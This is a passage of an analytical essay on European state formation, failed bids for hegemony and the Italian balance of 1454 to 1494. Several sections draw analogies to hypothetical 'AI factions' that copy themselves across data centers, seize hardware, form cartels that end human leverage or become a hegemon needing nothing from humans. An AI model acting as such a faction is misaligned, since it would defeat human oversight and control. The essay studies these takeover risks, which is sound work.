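Cederman and colleagues matched Abramson's maps with a list of 346 wars between states to see how much territory changed hands through war. Prussia and Russia grew mainly by war. The Habsburgs gained much of their core territory peacefully but expanded southeast by fighting the Ottomans. France gained slightly more land peacefully than by war between 1490 and 1790. The study probably understates the role of force, because it counts a province that a ruler surrendered under threat as a peaceful gain.

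The largest drops in the number of polities came in a few short bursts. France had annexed the German lands west of the Rhine, and the princes who lost territory there wanted compensation. In 1803 the Empire compensated them by abolishing more than a hundred small territories, including nearly all those under bishops and abbots and all but six of the free cities. In 1806 Napoleon's German allies absorbed dozens more, and the Empire itself dissolved. The German Confederation that replaced it in 1815 had 39 members.

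Italian and German unification removed most of the remaining polities. The Kingdom of Italy, founded in 1861, absorbed almost all the peninsula's other states within a decade. The German Empire of 1871 combined 25 states, most of which Prussia had already drawn into a federation after defeating Austria in 1866.

Many of the small German states had survived for centuries because the Empire's laws protected them and because Austria and Prussia would not let each other take them. They disappeared after France overturned that arrangement and they all lost their protection at once, not because they had been losing a long military contest. Weak parties that survive only because stronger ones restrain one another can therefore seem secure until shortly before they disappear.

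### Abramson's challenge to Tilly

Abramson found that small European states did not become rarer as armies grew, which is evidence against the view that expensive warfare favored large states. The mean area of a European state rose from about 33,000 to 71,000 square kilometers between 1400 and 1790, but a few very large states account for the increase. The median fell from about 15,000 square kilometers in 1100 to about 290 in 1790, which is smaller than Malta.

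Small states also lasted longer. Among states that had already survived a century, a state at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than a state at the 25th. Abramson found that this relationship did not change during the centuries when cannon and professional armies spread.

Before mass conscription, a rich city could hire soldiers as easily as a king could. Venice's revenue in the fifteenth century was 60 percent greater than France's. Genoa raised 40,000 men in 1295, while the French army at the end of the Hundred Years' War, a century and a half later, had about 14,000.

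Abramson argues that trade and the growth of towns kept much of Europe divided, especially in a belt from the Low Countries through the Rhineland to northern Italy. Abramson divided the map into squares of 10,000 square kilometers and estimated that doubling a square's urban population added between about 0.4 and 0.9 of a state. Because political division might also have helped towns grow, Abramson based the estimate on changes in how well the climate suited cereals, which affected how many townspeople the land could feed. This method assumes that climate affected the number of states only through towns. Good harvests might also have enriched rural lords, but Abramson calculates that the result would hold even if climate also had a moderate direct effect on the number of states.

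Cederman and colleagues reply that an average across states gives a tiny abbey the same weight as Russia. They apply the sum-of-squares index of concentration to states' shares of Europe's land, which gives the probability that two randomly chosen places belong to the same state. The index rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790, even though the number of states fell by less than a fifth. They also find that small states were more likely than large ones to disappear during wars but less likely to in peacetime, when dynastic unions could absorb large states.

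Their results support the idea that conquest builds on itself, since states that had already gained land by war tended to gain more in later wars. The pattern holds when they compare the same pair of states over time, but it is too weak to detect when they compare each state's total gains with its own earlier record. Distance and rough terrain also limited what states could take.

Cederman and colleagues make a good case that war enlarged the great powers, and Abramson makes a good case that it did not eliminate most small states before 1790. Tilly's mechanism therefore explains the growth of France or Prussia better than it explains the fall in the number of states. Similarly, many minor AI factions could survive for a long time beside a few very large ones without giving humans much leverage over the large ones.

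### Why the number rose again

Europe's territorial concentration stayed above 0.3 throughout the nineteenth century and fell after the First World War, when Austria-Hungary and other multiethnic empires collapsed. It rose briefly to about 0.37 under Hitler, then declined to 0.17 after the breakup of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. Europe now has more than 40 states, and decolonization after 1945 multiplied the number of states elsewhere.

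Nationalism best explains why so many new states appeared. It had helped unite Germans and Italians who lived in several states, but it divided empires in which many peoples lived under one ruler. The postwar norm against conquest cannot have started this process, because Europe's empires began to break up well before 1945, when the United Nations Charter prohibited the use of force against a state's territorial integrity.

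The norm may better explain why so few of the new states disappeared. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990 and a UN-authorized coalition expelled it the next year, though the coalition's members also wanted to keep Kuwait's oil out of Iraqi hands. Africa provides a better test. In 1964 African governments agreed to respect the borders they inherited from colonial rule. Many African states had weak armies, no nuclear ally and little trade with their neighbors, yet their neighbors rarely tried to absorb them. Some of those neighbors were probably too weak to conquer anyone, so even this evidence is not conclusive.

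Nuclear weapons help explain why great powers have avoided fighting one another directly, but they can also protect a conqueror. Fear of escalation is one reason NATO countries did not send troops to fight Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Trade lets states obtain goods without seizing territory, but European states traded heavily with one another before 1914 and still went to war.

States can also have selfish reasons to respect borders. Acharya and Lee (2018), in *Economic Foundations of the Territorial State System*, model the system as a cartel in which rulers recognize one another's territory to avoid competing for people to govern, which keeps tax revenues high. AI factions might divide up hardware in the same way. Such a cartel could preserve several factions but end the competition for human support that gives humans leverage.

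The norm against conquest never stopped states from taking small pieces of territory. Dan Altman argued in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) that states had largely given up trying to conquer whole countries but continued to seize parts of them. Russia tried to subdue a whole country when it advanced on Kyiv in 2022, and it failed. Cederman and colleagues see Russia's difficulties as a sign that norms and nationalism still make large conquests hard. But Ukrainian resistance and Western weapons account for much of that difficulty, and by the end of 2025 Russia still held about a fifth of the country.

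Support for the norm has weakened among governments. In February 2023, 141 members of the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution demanding that Russia withdraw from Ukraine. Two years later only 93 supported a similar resolution, and the United States voted against it. Some governments may have abstained to avoid taking sides in negotiations that Washington had begun. The norm depends on powerful states to punish violations, and it weakens when they make exceptions for themselves, as the United States has begun to do. In January 2025 Donald Trump refused to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, an American ally. A year later he threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed an American takeover, then dropped the threat and said he would not use force.

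### Fewer states, but as many great powers

In 1790 Europe had five great powers: Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia. In 1900 it still had five, with Germany in Prussia's place, or six counting Italy. Between those years, nearly nine in ten of the states on Abramson's map disappeared. Napoleon's bid for dominance also failed in that period, so the steepest fall in the number of European states did not produce a lasting hegemon.

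Territorial concentration is not a reliable sign of hegemony either. European Russia covers nearly 40 percent of Europe's land, which alone accounts for about 0.15 of the territorial concentration index's value of 0.17 at the start of this century. But Russia's economy was then much smaller than Italy's.

Still, it mattered who absorbed the small states. Prussia was the weakest of the five great powers in 1815, but it created the strongest power on the continent by uniting most of the other German states under its leadership. A fall in the number of AI factions would be similarly dangerous if one of the largest gained most of what the others lost.

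## Why no state conquered all of Europe

All five major attempts to dominate Europe failed. The Habsburgs made the first in the sixteenth century, Louis XIV and Napoleon made the next two, and Germany, which Prussia had united in 1871, made the last two. Much of the confidence that balances of power restore themselves rests on these failures.

### The five attempts

By 1519 Charles V had inherited Spain, the Low Countries, southern Italy and Austria through his ancestors' marriages, and the German princes had elected him emperor. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the closest that one ruler came to uniting Europe after Rome fell, although Charles governed his lands as separate kingdoms. Catholic France allied with the Muslim Ottoman Empire against him in 1536, and Protestant princes in Germany formed their own league. England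 sometimes took his side. Maurice of Saxony, a Protestant, fought for him in 1547 and against him in 1552. Charles could never concentrate on one enemy for long, and when he abdicated he split his lands between his brother and his son, Philip II of Spain.

Philip II of Spain gained Portugal in 1580, and around 1590 he was supplying money and troops to a Catholic faction in France's civil war. But Dutch rebels had been fighting him since 1568, his Armada failed to invade England in 1588, and his Austrian relatives gave him little help. In 1596 England, France and the Dutch allied against him, and his government again defaulted on its debts.

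According to figures in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions* (Koyama, 2021), Louis XIV's France had about 400,000 soldiers in 1695, four times as many as England. England had helped Louis attack the Dutch in 1672, but from 1689 England, the Dutch and Austria led two large coalitions against him. Bavaria took his side in the second of these wars, which began after his grandson inherited Spain. By 1709 war and famine had nearly ruined France. Then, in 1711, the coalition's candidate for the Spanish throne inherited Austria. Britain made peace rather than help unite Spain and Austria under one ruler, as they had been under Charles V. Louis's grandson kept Spain on condition that nobody ever rule both it and France.

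By 1810 Napoleon had annexed, defeated or allied with most of the continent west of Russia. Britain kept fighting, and his efforts to close Europe's ports to British trade helped draw him into Spain in 1808 and Russia in 1812. He lost most of his army there. Prussia and Austria, which had both sent troops to help him invade Russia, changed sides in 1813.

Historians still dispute whether Germany went to war in 1914 to dominate Europe, but a complete victory would probably have made it dominant. Austria-Hungary, the Ottoman Empire and Bulgaria fought beside it. Italy, formally an ally, stayed neutral and then joined the other side. Germany forced Russia to make peace in March 1918, but its last offensives in the west failed as American troops arrived in large numbers, and by then Germany was exhausted.

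Hitler arguably came closer than any of them. In late 1942 Germany and its allies held most of the continent from the Atlantic to the Volga. Stalin had stood aside for almost two years and supplied Germany with oil and grain. Italy, Hungary and Romania had joined Germany, while Sweden, Switzerland and Spain stayed out. But Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941 with Britain still undefeated, and declared war on the United States six months later. Those three countries together had far greater resources than Germany, and the Soviet army did most of the fighting that destroyed the German army. Soviet and American troops met in the middle of Germany in 1945, and their governments divided Europe between them. Once again no single state ruled all of Europe, but its own great powers no longer controlled what happened there.

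### How regularly coalitions formed

Every attempt to conquer Europe met resistance, though rarely from all the other states at once. The political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson studied how regular this resistance was from 1495 to 1999. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson 2007) summarizes their earlier finding that the great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to hegemony in Europe, but not against leading land powers that were weaker.

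This supports a limited version of Waltz's theory, in which states balance once the danger is serious. It does not contradict Wohlforth's view that states stop resisting a leader that is too far ahead, because no European land power kept a large enough lead for long enough to test that view.

States treated sea powers differently from land powers. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that coalitions against the leading sea power became fewer and smaller as naval power became more concentrated in that state. States also allied with it more often than against it. Levy and Thompson's explanation is that sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. Whiteneck similarly argues that Britain, which led five coalitions against France between 1793 and 1815, did not threaten its partners' borders. Indian rulers had much less reason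 to trust Britain, which was conquering large parts of their subcontinent in the same years.

The European states therefore balanced against the state with the strongest army, with help from the state with the strongest navy. If they had opposed whichever state was strongest overall, as a simple reading of Waltz suggests, some of these coalitions would have lacked the member that paid for them.

Coalitions could also form regularly without being the reason contenders failed. Rosecrance and Lo argued that Europe did not balance against Napoleon between 1798 and 1813, and did so only after his defeat in Russia. Whiteneck replies that the struggle had begun in 1792, and that many states sided with France only after threats or military defeat. This is a good answer to the charge that they joined Napoleon for profit. But the coalition that finally beat him came together after he had lost his largest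 army in Russia, and much of that loss was due to the country's size, disease and the failure of his supplies.

### A simulation of Europe's geography

Distance and terrain might have kept Europe divided even without alliances. Jared Diamond argued in the 1990s that mountains, forests and an indented coastline kept Europe divided, while China had fewer such barriers. Critics replied that China is more mountainous than Europe. About a third of China's traditional farming territory lies above 1,000 meters, compared with about 6 percent of Europe.

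Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues tested Diamond's idea by simulating conquest on a map of the world. They divided the land into hexagons with a radius of 28 kilometers, roughly a day's walk. The simulation starts in 1000 BC, with every hexagon an independent polity, and runs in five-year steps until AD 1500.

At each step, a hexagon may come into conflict with a neighbor, and fertile hexagons do so more often. If different polities own the two hexagons, they fight a war, which polity *i* wins against polity *j* with probability

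*Yᵢ* / [(*Yᵢ* + *Yⱼ*) × (1 + *g*)]

Here *Y* is the total farm output of all the land a polity owns, and *g* is the higher of the two hexagons' scores for rough terrain and extreme heat or cold. The winner takes only the disputed hexagon. On easy ground, where *g* is 0, a polity with three times its opponent's output wins 75 percent of the time and otherwise loses. On very rugged terrain, where *g* is 2, it wins 25 percent of the time and loses about 8 percent of the time. The other two-thirds of wars change nothing.

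In this model, which divides the map into hexagons, each hexagon a polity conquers makes it stronger in the next war. Wars across the sea are rarer than wars on land and possible only at distances up to about 330 kilometers, and a polity can use only a third of the resources it has overseas. Hexagons on a border can also break away, especially if the terrain is difficult or the polity has long borders.

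The simulation measures unification with the sum-of-squares index of territorial concentration, which equals 1 when a single state holds all the territory. Over 30 runs, China's index passed 0.5 around AD 500 and approached 1 by the end, while Europe's was still about 0.2 in 1500. The team then changed the map to find out why the two regions differed.

| Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| No obstacles from heat or cold | China still unifies first, but Europe becomes more unified than before |
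| No obstacles from terrain, climate or sea | China unifies first, and Europe follows a few centuries later |
| Equally fertile land everywhere | Almost the same as the original result |
| No obstacles and equally fertile land | China and Europe unify at a similar pace |

China differs from Europe mainly in where its mountains and fertile land are. Its mountains are mostly in the south and west, which leaves a large, flat, fertile plain in the north. Once one state controls that plain, no other region can match its resources. In Europe, mountains and water separate Spain, Italy, Britain and Scandinavia from one another and from the northern plain, and fertile land is scattered, so several medium-sized states develop at about the same time.

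In the model, either barriers or the location of fertile land is enough to make China unify first. Barriers matter much more for whether Europe stays divided, since without them scattered farmland only delayed its unification. However, removing the barriers also stops all secession in the model, so the experiment cannot be used to separate the difficulty of conquering land from the difficulty of keeping it. Keeping it was a large part of the problem. The team calculates that a state covering all of Europe would have to reconquer about 90 hexagons every 250 years to make up for secessions, compared with only about 22 for a state covering China.

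In the model by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, polities never form alliances, yet Europe stays divided. Balancing may therefore have been less necessary than Waltz thought. They expect alliances to strengthen their result, because Europe had several strong bases for resistance, while the neighbors of a united northern China had good reason to submit. But they did not simulate this, and the six states that faced Qin had the means to resist it for a long time.

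The simulation also stops in 1500, before any of the five attempts. Railways and tanks later made mountains and distance easier to overcome, so the result applies better to Charles V than to Hitler. Outside Eurasia, the original version wrongly put large empires in Argentina, the eastern United States and much of sub-Saharan Africa. The team got closer to the historical pattern by adjusting for disease, the slow spread of maize and a later start to conquest in Africa. These corrections are reasonable, but the team made them after seeing the errors, so the model's success in Eurasia is weaker evidence for a general theory.

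### Why Rome had no successor

Rome ruled most of Europe, so geography can't have made an empire impossible. Scheidel points out in *Escape from Rome* that Rome ruled more than 80 percent of Europe's population and that no later power ruled more than about 20 percent. The second figure must exclude brief wartime occupations, since Hitler controlled far more than 20 percent of Europeans in 1942, but it holds for states that lasted.

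Rome grew up at the edge of the ancient state system, far from the great powers of the Near East. It also put an unusually large share of its people into its armies, which Koyama estimates at 5.3 percent in 225 BC, compared with 2 percent for France under Louis XIV. Early control of the Mediterranean let Rome move those armies by sea. Scheidel told Stanford News in 2019 that other societies fell one by one in that period, whereas in later Europe many competing states kept any one of them from subduing the rest.

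After Rome fell, western European rulers gradually lost the ability to collect its land tax and their armies shrank, whereas Chinese dynasties rebuilt their tax system after each collapse. Scheidel also thinks that China's closeness to the steppe, with its mounted armies, encouraged large states there. He considers seven occasions between the sixth century and the early nineteenth when someone might have rebuilt a European empire, including the Habsburg and French attempts, and argues that no small, plausible change to events would have been enough for any of them to succeed. This judgment about hypothetical events is harder to accept for Germany in 1940 or 1941, which his book discusses only in a coda.

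The simulation gives him some support. When Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues started it from the map of AD 250, with Rome intact and China split into three, Europe still broke up and China still reunited. It produced a large Mediterranean empire from scratch only when they gave Rome both better harvests and a military advantage, and even that empire usually stopped at the Alps.

Division also created groups with an interest in keeping Europe divided. Koyama describes how the medieval Catholic Church helped prevent any king from dominating by playing kings against one another. Some people hope humans could do something similar among AI factions. But the Church could offer kings legitimacy, which they couldn't give themselves, and it lost much of its influence wherever rulers became strong enough to tax and coerce their subjects without it.

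### Powers at the edge of Europe

In Dehio's explanation of the European balance, the outsiders were on both sides of the continent and could bring in resources from elsewhere. In the west, the Dutch and the British drew on overseas trade, and the United States later sent armies. In the east, the Ottomans held back Charles V, and Russia helped defeat Napoleon and Hitler. The eastern half of this pattern fits Louis XIV badly, because the Ottomans helped him by fighting Austria for much of his reign.

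Thompson (1992), in *Dehio, Long Cycles, and the Geohistorical Context of Structural Transition*, tested part of this idea for the years 1494 to 1945, collecting army sizes from about 150 sources and measuring naval power by counting the leading warships of each period. Land power in Europe and sea power worldwide were most concentrated at different times. When sea power was dispersed, a land power tended to rise, and the threat it posed helped concentrate sea power again under one leader.

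Thompson follows Dehio in arguing that land powers tended to wear themselves out in battle, while sea powers declined mostly because they lost their lead in technology. Dehio also blamed German historians for assuming that Germany could become a world power before 1914 without Britain seeing it as an acute threat.

If Dehio is right, Europe's balance of power depended on strong outside powers being available to restore it, and each intervention brought in a larger power than the last. By 1945 the outside powers were strong enough to divide the continent between them.

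### How much five failures prove

Five failures are a small sample, even if each was independent of the others. If every attempt had a 45 percent chance of success, all five would still fail about 5 percent of the time. A much lower chance of success would not guarantee a lasting balance. If each attempt had a 20 percent chance, at least one of the five would succeed about two times in three.

The attempts were also far from independent. The English Channel protected Britain every time, and Napoleon and Hitler both had to cross the same long distances in Russia. Germany's second war was in many ways a continuation of its first, against mostly the same enemies. Prospect's *The 500 year war* reviews a history by Brendan Simms that treats the period from Charles V to Stalin as one long contest, fought mainly over Germany. If the five attempts amount to only two independent trials, each trial's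 chance of success could have been as high as 78 percent by the same 5 percent standard, since both would still fail about 5 percent of the time.

Europe's long record of failed bids for hegemony is weaker evidence for a lasting balance of power than it looks, because only a system that stays divided can accumulate many failures. If Charles V had won, there would have been no later failure by Louis XIV to count. Starting the record in 1500 leaves out Rome, and the Chinese states also had a long record of stopping contenders before Qin conquered them.

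No single military technology explains why every attempt to conquer Europe failed, since the contenders' armies ranged from Charles V's pikemen to Hitler's tank divisions. Every contender faced several strong opponents who were hard to reach and had enough time to act together.

### Which obstacles an AI faction would face

Oceans would do little to stop factions that can copy themselves between data centers. For them, the nearest equivalent of a mountain range is anything that makes most attacks end with neither side taking anything from the other, such as secure software, data centers with no outside connection, or armed guards around the chips. If these defenses work well, several factions might survive, as Europe's states did. Otherwise, the contest would look more like the simulation without barriers, in which even Europe ended up mostly under one ruler.

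Secession might also be less of a problem for a faction that replaced defeated systems with copies of itself, whereas Charles V could not replace the Dutch and the Germans he governed. The copies could also fight on many fronts at once, although they would have to share a limited supply of chips and electricity.

Threatened factions could negotiate a coalition much faster than the courts of Europe did, but they might also have far less time. Britain and France had been at war for most of two decades before Austria, Prussia and Russia all fought Napoleon together, and Britain could wait because he could not cross the Channel. A faction that lost its hardware in the first hours of a conflict would have no such chance to recover.

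If AI factions already operated worldwide, there would be no outside power to intervene as America did in Europe. Human governments might fill that role for a while, as long as they still controlled enough power plants, chip factories and weapons to decide the outcome. But they might not act in time. Levy and Thompson found that states tended not to ally against the leading sea power. Similarly, a faction that traded on good terms and took nobody's territory could gain human and AI allies as its lead grew, and meet serious resistance only if it began to seize territory as a land power would.

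## The Italian balance from 1454 to 1494

Strong outsiders helped keep Europe divided. In Italy, they ended a balance that five smaller powers had kept among themselves for forty years.

### Five powers and the Peace of Lodi

Venice was a republic with an overseas empire and a large territory on the Italian mainland. Milan was a duchy that controlled most of Lombardy. Florence was rich but had less land, and the Medici, a family of bankers, dominated its republican government. The pope ruled central Italy, although many local lords there barely obeyed him. In the south, Alfonso of Aragon had won the Kingdom of Naples from a French family, the Angevins, who still claimed it. Smaller states such as Genoa, Siena and Ferrara survived among these five larger states.

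According to *Florence and North Italy*, nobody had a realistic chance of uniting Italy after 1414, because Florence, Milan and Venice were each strong enough to check a bid for hegemony. The last Visconti duke of Milan died in 1447 without a legitimate son, and Venice tried to take advantage. But Francesco Sforza, a mercenary captain whom the Milanese had hired to defend them, made himself duke in 1450. Florence had been Venice's ally for a generation, but Cosimo de' Medici now decided that Venice was the greater danger. He backed the new duke, which also protected the money he had lent Sforza. Naples joined Venice, and from 1452 two fairly equal leagues were at war.

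By 1454 both sides had reasons to stop fighting. The Ottomans had captured Constantinople the year before, and Venice expected to be their next target. Florence was sending Sforza less money. French troops who had come to help Milan and Florence fought so savagely that they frightened their own allies. Venice and Sforza made peace at Lodi in April 1454, and in August they and Florence formed the Italian League. Naples and the pope joined early the next year.

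The members of the Italic League promised to defend one another's Italian territory for 25 years. They agreed on how many troops each would maintain and to consult whenever war threatened. If one member attacked another, the rest were to expel it and punish it together. On paper, these terms went further than a balance of power because they obliged members to resist any aggressor, however weak.

The League soon failed its first test. Alfonso had joined on condition that it exclude Genoa, which he then attacked. Sforza sent the Genoese 200 infantry, and the other members did little more than protest. In 1458 Genoa put itself under the king of France.

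### How the states checked one another

Somaini (2026) explains in *Riccardo Fubini e la "buona vecchia scuola storica"* that the historian Riccardo Fubini separated the League from the balance that followed it because the League depended on trust. The later balance came from mistrust, as states made separate alliances to stop one another from gaining too much. Milan, Florence and Naples allied in 1467, and Venice answered with an agreement with Savoy, which the pope joined the next year. By 1474 Milan and Florence were allied with Venice against Naples and the pope.

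Resident ambassadors made these switches of alliance easier. Ambassadors had usually gone abroad for a single negotiation, but by 1460 the main Italian states routinely kept permanent ones at one another's courts. They reported on troop movements and intrigues, and they could sound out a new ally without the publicity of a special mission. After assassins killed the duke of Milan in 1476, ambassadors quickly made clear that the major powers would not let anyone exploit the crisis.

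Most soldiers were mercenaries on fixed-term contracts, so a threatened state with money could hire an army quickly, and might even hire its enemy's captain. This favored rich Florence, which had few soldiers of its own. Captains also had little reason to risk their men in battle. *The Romagna campaign of 1494* (2014) quotes the Florentine Luca Landucci, who complained in 1478 that the soldiers' rule seemed to be "You pillage there and we will pillage here." Slow campaigns gave governments time to negotiate before anyone suffered a decisive defeat. But Sforza's career had shown that a captain could take over the state that hired him.

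### The Pazzi War and the War of Ferrara

In April 1478 members of the Pazzi, a rival banking family, tried to kill Cosimo's grandson Lorenzo de' Medici and his brother in Florence's cathedral. His brother died, but Lorenzo escaped. Pope Sixtus IV, whose nephew had helped plan the attack, then went to war with Florence, and Naples fought on his side. Florence's allies, Milan and Venice, gave it limited help, and by late 1479 Florence was losing.

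Lorenzo sailed to Naples and persuaded its king, Alfonso's son Ferrante, to make peace in 1480. This isolated the pope and, according to *Italské státy na konci 15. století* (Šebelová 2014), defeated his family's plans to dominate Italy. A Neapolitan army remained in Siena, however, and seemed likely to take control there until the Ottomans landed at Otranto in August and Ferrante needed it at home. The Ottoman landing therefore did much to restore the balance, although diplomacy had saved Florence.

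Two years later Venice attacked Ferrara with the encouragement of Pope Sixtus IV. Milan, Florence and Naples supported Ferrara. Sixtus changed sides at the end of 1482, apparently alarmed by how much Venice might gain, and later placed Venice under interdict. Ferrara survived, but when the war ended in 1484 Venice kept the Polesine, a district it had taken from Ferrara.

Both wars fit Waltz's theory fairly well, because the attacker lost an ally as it came closer to success. During the second war, in 1483 and 1484, Venice also urged the duke of Lorraine to claim Naples and the duke of Orléans to claim Milan. Neither duke invaded, but Venice, which was losing the contest within Italy, had tried to bring in outsiders a decade before Milan succeeded in doing so.

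### Whether Lorenzo designed the balance

The Florentine statesman Francesco Guicciardini, who was eleven when the French invaded, wrote the classic account of these years. In a modern translation, *History of Italy and History of Florence* (Guicciardini 1964), Lorenzo de' Medici deliberately maintains the balance because any gain by a larger state would endanger Florence. Naples, Milan and Florence renewed their alliance in 1480, mainly to contain Venice, which was stronger than any one of them but much weaker than all three together. The allies distrusted one another, but Guicciardini thought their distrust made them quicker to suppress trouble.

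Later historians have found this picture too flattering. Garrett Mattingly counted six wars between Lodi and the French invasion, and argued that Italians idealized the period because what followed was so much worse. Michael Mallett and Christine Shaw describe the leagues as nominally defensive but say they often served rival ambitions. Fubini accepted that Lorenzo maintained the balance in the 1480s, but thought the system was unstable because all the main powers still hoped to expand. Lazzarini, in *A Spider's Web*, treats even the League as one episode in continuous negotiations.

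How peaceful the period looks depends on what counts as war. Mattingly thought there was no serious fighting in almost three years out of four. Somaini lists seven main conflicts between 1459 and 1486, and at least one of them was under way in 18 of the 40 calendar years from 1454 to 1493. Including the attack on Genoa adds about three more years. But all five powers survived, and none came to dominate the others. A balance can evidently last for decades without much peace or trust, and without one person managing it, since this one had worked for years before Lorenzo had much influence.

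The Italian balance lasted forty years, which is also less than the average in Wilkinson's two series. Tilly (1994) offers one reason it lasted even that long. In *Entanglements of European Cities and States*, he writes that larger powers returned to Italy at the end of the century, when France had finally recovered from plague and the Hundred Years' War.

### Milan's quarrel with Naples

Ludovico Sforza, Francesco's son, ruled Milan in the name of his nephew Gian Galeazzo and did not intend to give up power when the nephew grew up. Gian Galeazzo's wife was Ferrante's granddaughter, and she begged her family in Naples to help. Ludovico had taxed the Milanese heavily, and many of them sympathized with the nephew.

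Lorenzo had mediated between Ludovico and Ferrante, but he died in April 1492. In Guicciardini's account, Lorenzo's son Piero secretly allied with Naples, which left Ludovico without the Florentine support he relied on for security. *Piero di Lorenzo de' Medici and the Crisis of Renaissance Italy* questions this, arguing that Piero was wary of Ferrante and secretly tried to preserve the old balance. If so, Ludovico may have acted on a threat that was partly imaginary, although he could not easily have known that.

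A minor sale of property made the quarrel worse. Virginio Orsini, a captain in Neapolitan service, bought some castles near Rome with money that came mostly from Ferrante. Pope Alexander VI objected, and in April 1493 he formed a league with Venice and Milan. Ludovico had found new allies, as threatened states should under balance-of-power theory. But he doubted that they would stay loyal, so he encouraged Charles VIII of France, who had inherited the Angevin claim to Naples, to conquer it.

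Ludovico promised Charles passage through Milan, 500 soldiers, the use of Genoa's port and a loan of 200,000 ducats. In return Charles promised to protect Ludovico's rule. A generation earlier, Ludovico's father, Francesco Sforza, had faced the same choice and helped Ferrante, an enemy's son, defeat an Angevin invasion because he thought a French ruler in Naples would be too dangerous for Milan. Ludovico was less secure, and Naples seemed a closer danger than France.

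Guicciardini reports that the duke of Ferrara also encouraged the plan. The duke wanted the Polesine back from Venice and saw no way to recover it unless an upheaval of all Italy upset the balance.

### The French invasion

France had far more people than any Italian state. Venice had collected more revenue than the French crown earlier in the century, but France had since driven the English out of Normandy and Guienne and acquired Burgundy, Provence and Brittany. Charles VIII invaded with about 25,000 men, including some 8,000 Swiss, and light bronze cannon that horses could pull as fast as the army marched. The University of Oxford's *French invasion of Italy, 1494* calls this artillery the secret of his success and notes that eight major strongholds fell in little more than a year.

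Politics contributed at least as much as artillery to Charles's success. He first secured peace with his neighbors by returning Roussillon to Spain and Artois to the Habsburgs. His Italian opponents then failed to unite. Ludovico had spent the summer of 1493 assuring Ferrante, the pope and Piero separately that he would try to restrain Charles. Venice stayed neutral. France threatened to shut out Florentine merchants, and when the French army arrived, Piero handed over Florence's main fortresses without consulting his government. The Florentines expelled him for it. The pope had promised to help defend Naples, but he let the French through Rome.

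By then Ferrante had died and his successor had abdicated. According to EBSCO's *Charles VIII of France Invades Italy*, a revolt by the barons drove out the next king, and Charles entered Naples almost unopposed on 22 February 1495. Many of his new subjects had disliked their old rulers more than they feared a foreign one, but his harsh treatment of the nobles soon changed that.

Within weeks, Venice, the pope and Ludovico himself allied with Spain and the Habsburg ruler Maximilian against Charles. In July they met him at Fornovo with a much larger army. He fought his way home but soon lost Naples. Italian states could still balance against an invader, but they did it by inviting in two more outside powers.

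### From French invasion to Spanish predominance

Venice had encouraged Charles's successor, Louis XII, to claim Milan when he was still duke of Orléans. In 1499 it secretly allied with him in return for part of the duchy. The French took Milan that year, captured Ludovico in 1500 and kept him prisoner until he died. Louis then agreed with Spain to divide Naples, but the two soon fought over it, and by 1504 Spain held the whole kingdom.

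France and Spain continued to fight in Italy, with truces, until the Peace of Cateau-Cambrésis in 1559. By then the king of Spain ruled both Milan and Naples. Florence had become a duchy under the Medici, whom a Habsburg army had restored to power. Venice and the Papal States remained independent, but no Italian state could now match Spain. The Italian balance had given way to Spanish hegemony, even though the Habsburgs failed to dominate Europe in the same wars.

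Rospocher's *The Italian Wars (1494-1559)* (2020), a review of Shaw and Mallett's book, quotes their judgment that Spanish predominance affected many Italians' lives "little, if at all." But the king of Spain still needed Italians to farm, pay taxes and serve in his armies, while an AI hegemon might need nothing comparable from humans.

### Why a larger outsider breaks a balance

An outsider weaker than all the members together can still win if they don't unite against it. Suppose Venice has a strength of 6, Milan and Naples 4 each, and Florence and the pope 3 each. No member can dominate, because even Venice faces a combined strength of 14. An outsider with a strength of 12 would also lose to all five, who have 20. But if Milan joins the outsider and Venice stays neutral, the outsider's side has 16 and the other three members have only 10.

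A member that is losing has a reason to invite in an outside power. The invitation may save it immediately, while the danger from the outsider comes later and threatens every member. The losing member can also help the outsider without giving up much, as Ludovico did by providing a port and a road through his territory. Other members may invite an outsider first if they expect a rival to do so.

Such invitations were common in Italy. Milan and Florence had brought in French troops during the war before Lodi, Genoa had turned to France in 1458, and Venice had tried to interest two French dukes in the 1480s. Louis XI of France, Charles's father, repeatedly declined to conquer Naples because he thought Italian wars would not be worth it for France. Charles accepted at 22, against the advice of most of his great nobles. Charles's character explains why the invasion came in 1494, but Louis XII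 had his own claim to Milan and might well have invaded anyway. A more skillful Lorenzo could probably have delayed the invasion, but not reduced France's advantage in size.

A balance among small powers therefore lasts only while much larger powers cannot or will not intervene. In the wider European system, outsiders such as Britain and Russia mostly fought against whichever state was strongest. France and Spain, by contrast, wanted Italian territory, and each could keep what it took unless the other stopped it.

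### A stronger newcomer among AI factions

Among AI factions, the nearest equivalent of France would be a newer and much more capable system that a company or government might train after the existing factions have reached a balance. A losing faction might help by offering chips, research or access to a rival's systems in return for protection. Like Ludovico, the faction would then depend on a promise it could not enforce.

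The League was meant to close Italy to foreign powers. A similar agreement to forbid such training would have to deal with the member that expects to lose, since that member gains least from keeping the present order. It would also have to detect secret preparations. Ambassadors and merchants reported French plans for more than a year before Charles crossed the Alps, but a training run might be easier to hide.

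Humans could bring in the newcomer themselves. If they were losing influence over the existing factions, they might train a stronger system, hoping it would take their side. That could rescue them if they had learned to align it, but otherwise they would be repeating Ludovico's mistake, with even less ability to change sides afterward.

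## What formal models and simulations predict

Models let researchers change one condition at a time and see whether several powers still survive. For example, they can remove alliances from a model, whereas historians can't rerun Europe's past without alliances to see whether it would have stayed divided. Researchers have used game theory, computer simulations and, more recently, language models that play strategy games.

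### Surviving by being needed

In *The Balance of Power* (1989), Ordeshook, Niou and Rose model a world in which a fixed total of resources is divided among states. States want resources for their own sake and also use them to fight. Any state or coalition with more than half of the total can take whatever the others have.

A system has *system stability* if no state risks losing its independence. It has *resource stability* if only differences in economic growth can change the states' shares of resources. Van Belle (1998), in *Balance of Power and System Stability*, calls a resource-stable system frozen. No state in it can disappear, because none can lose resources. But all the states can also survive in a system where resources keep changing hands.

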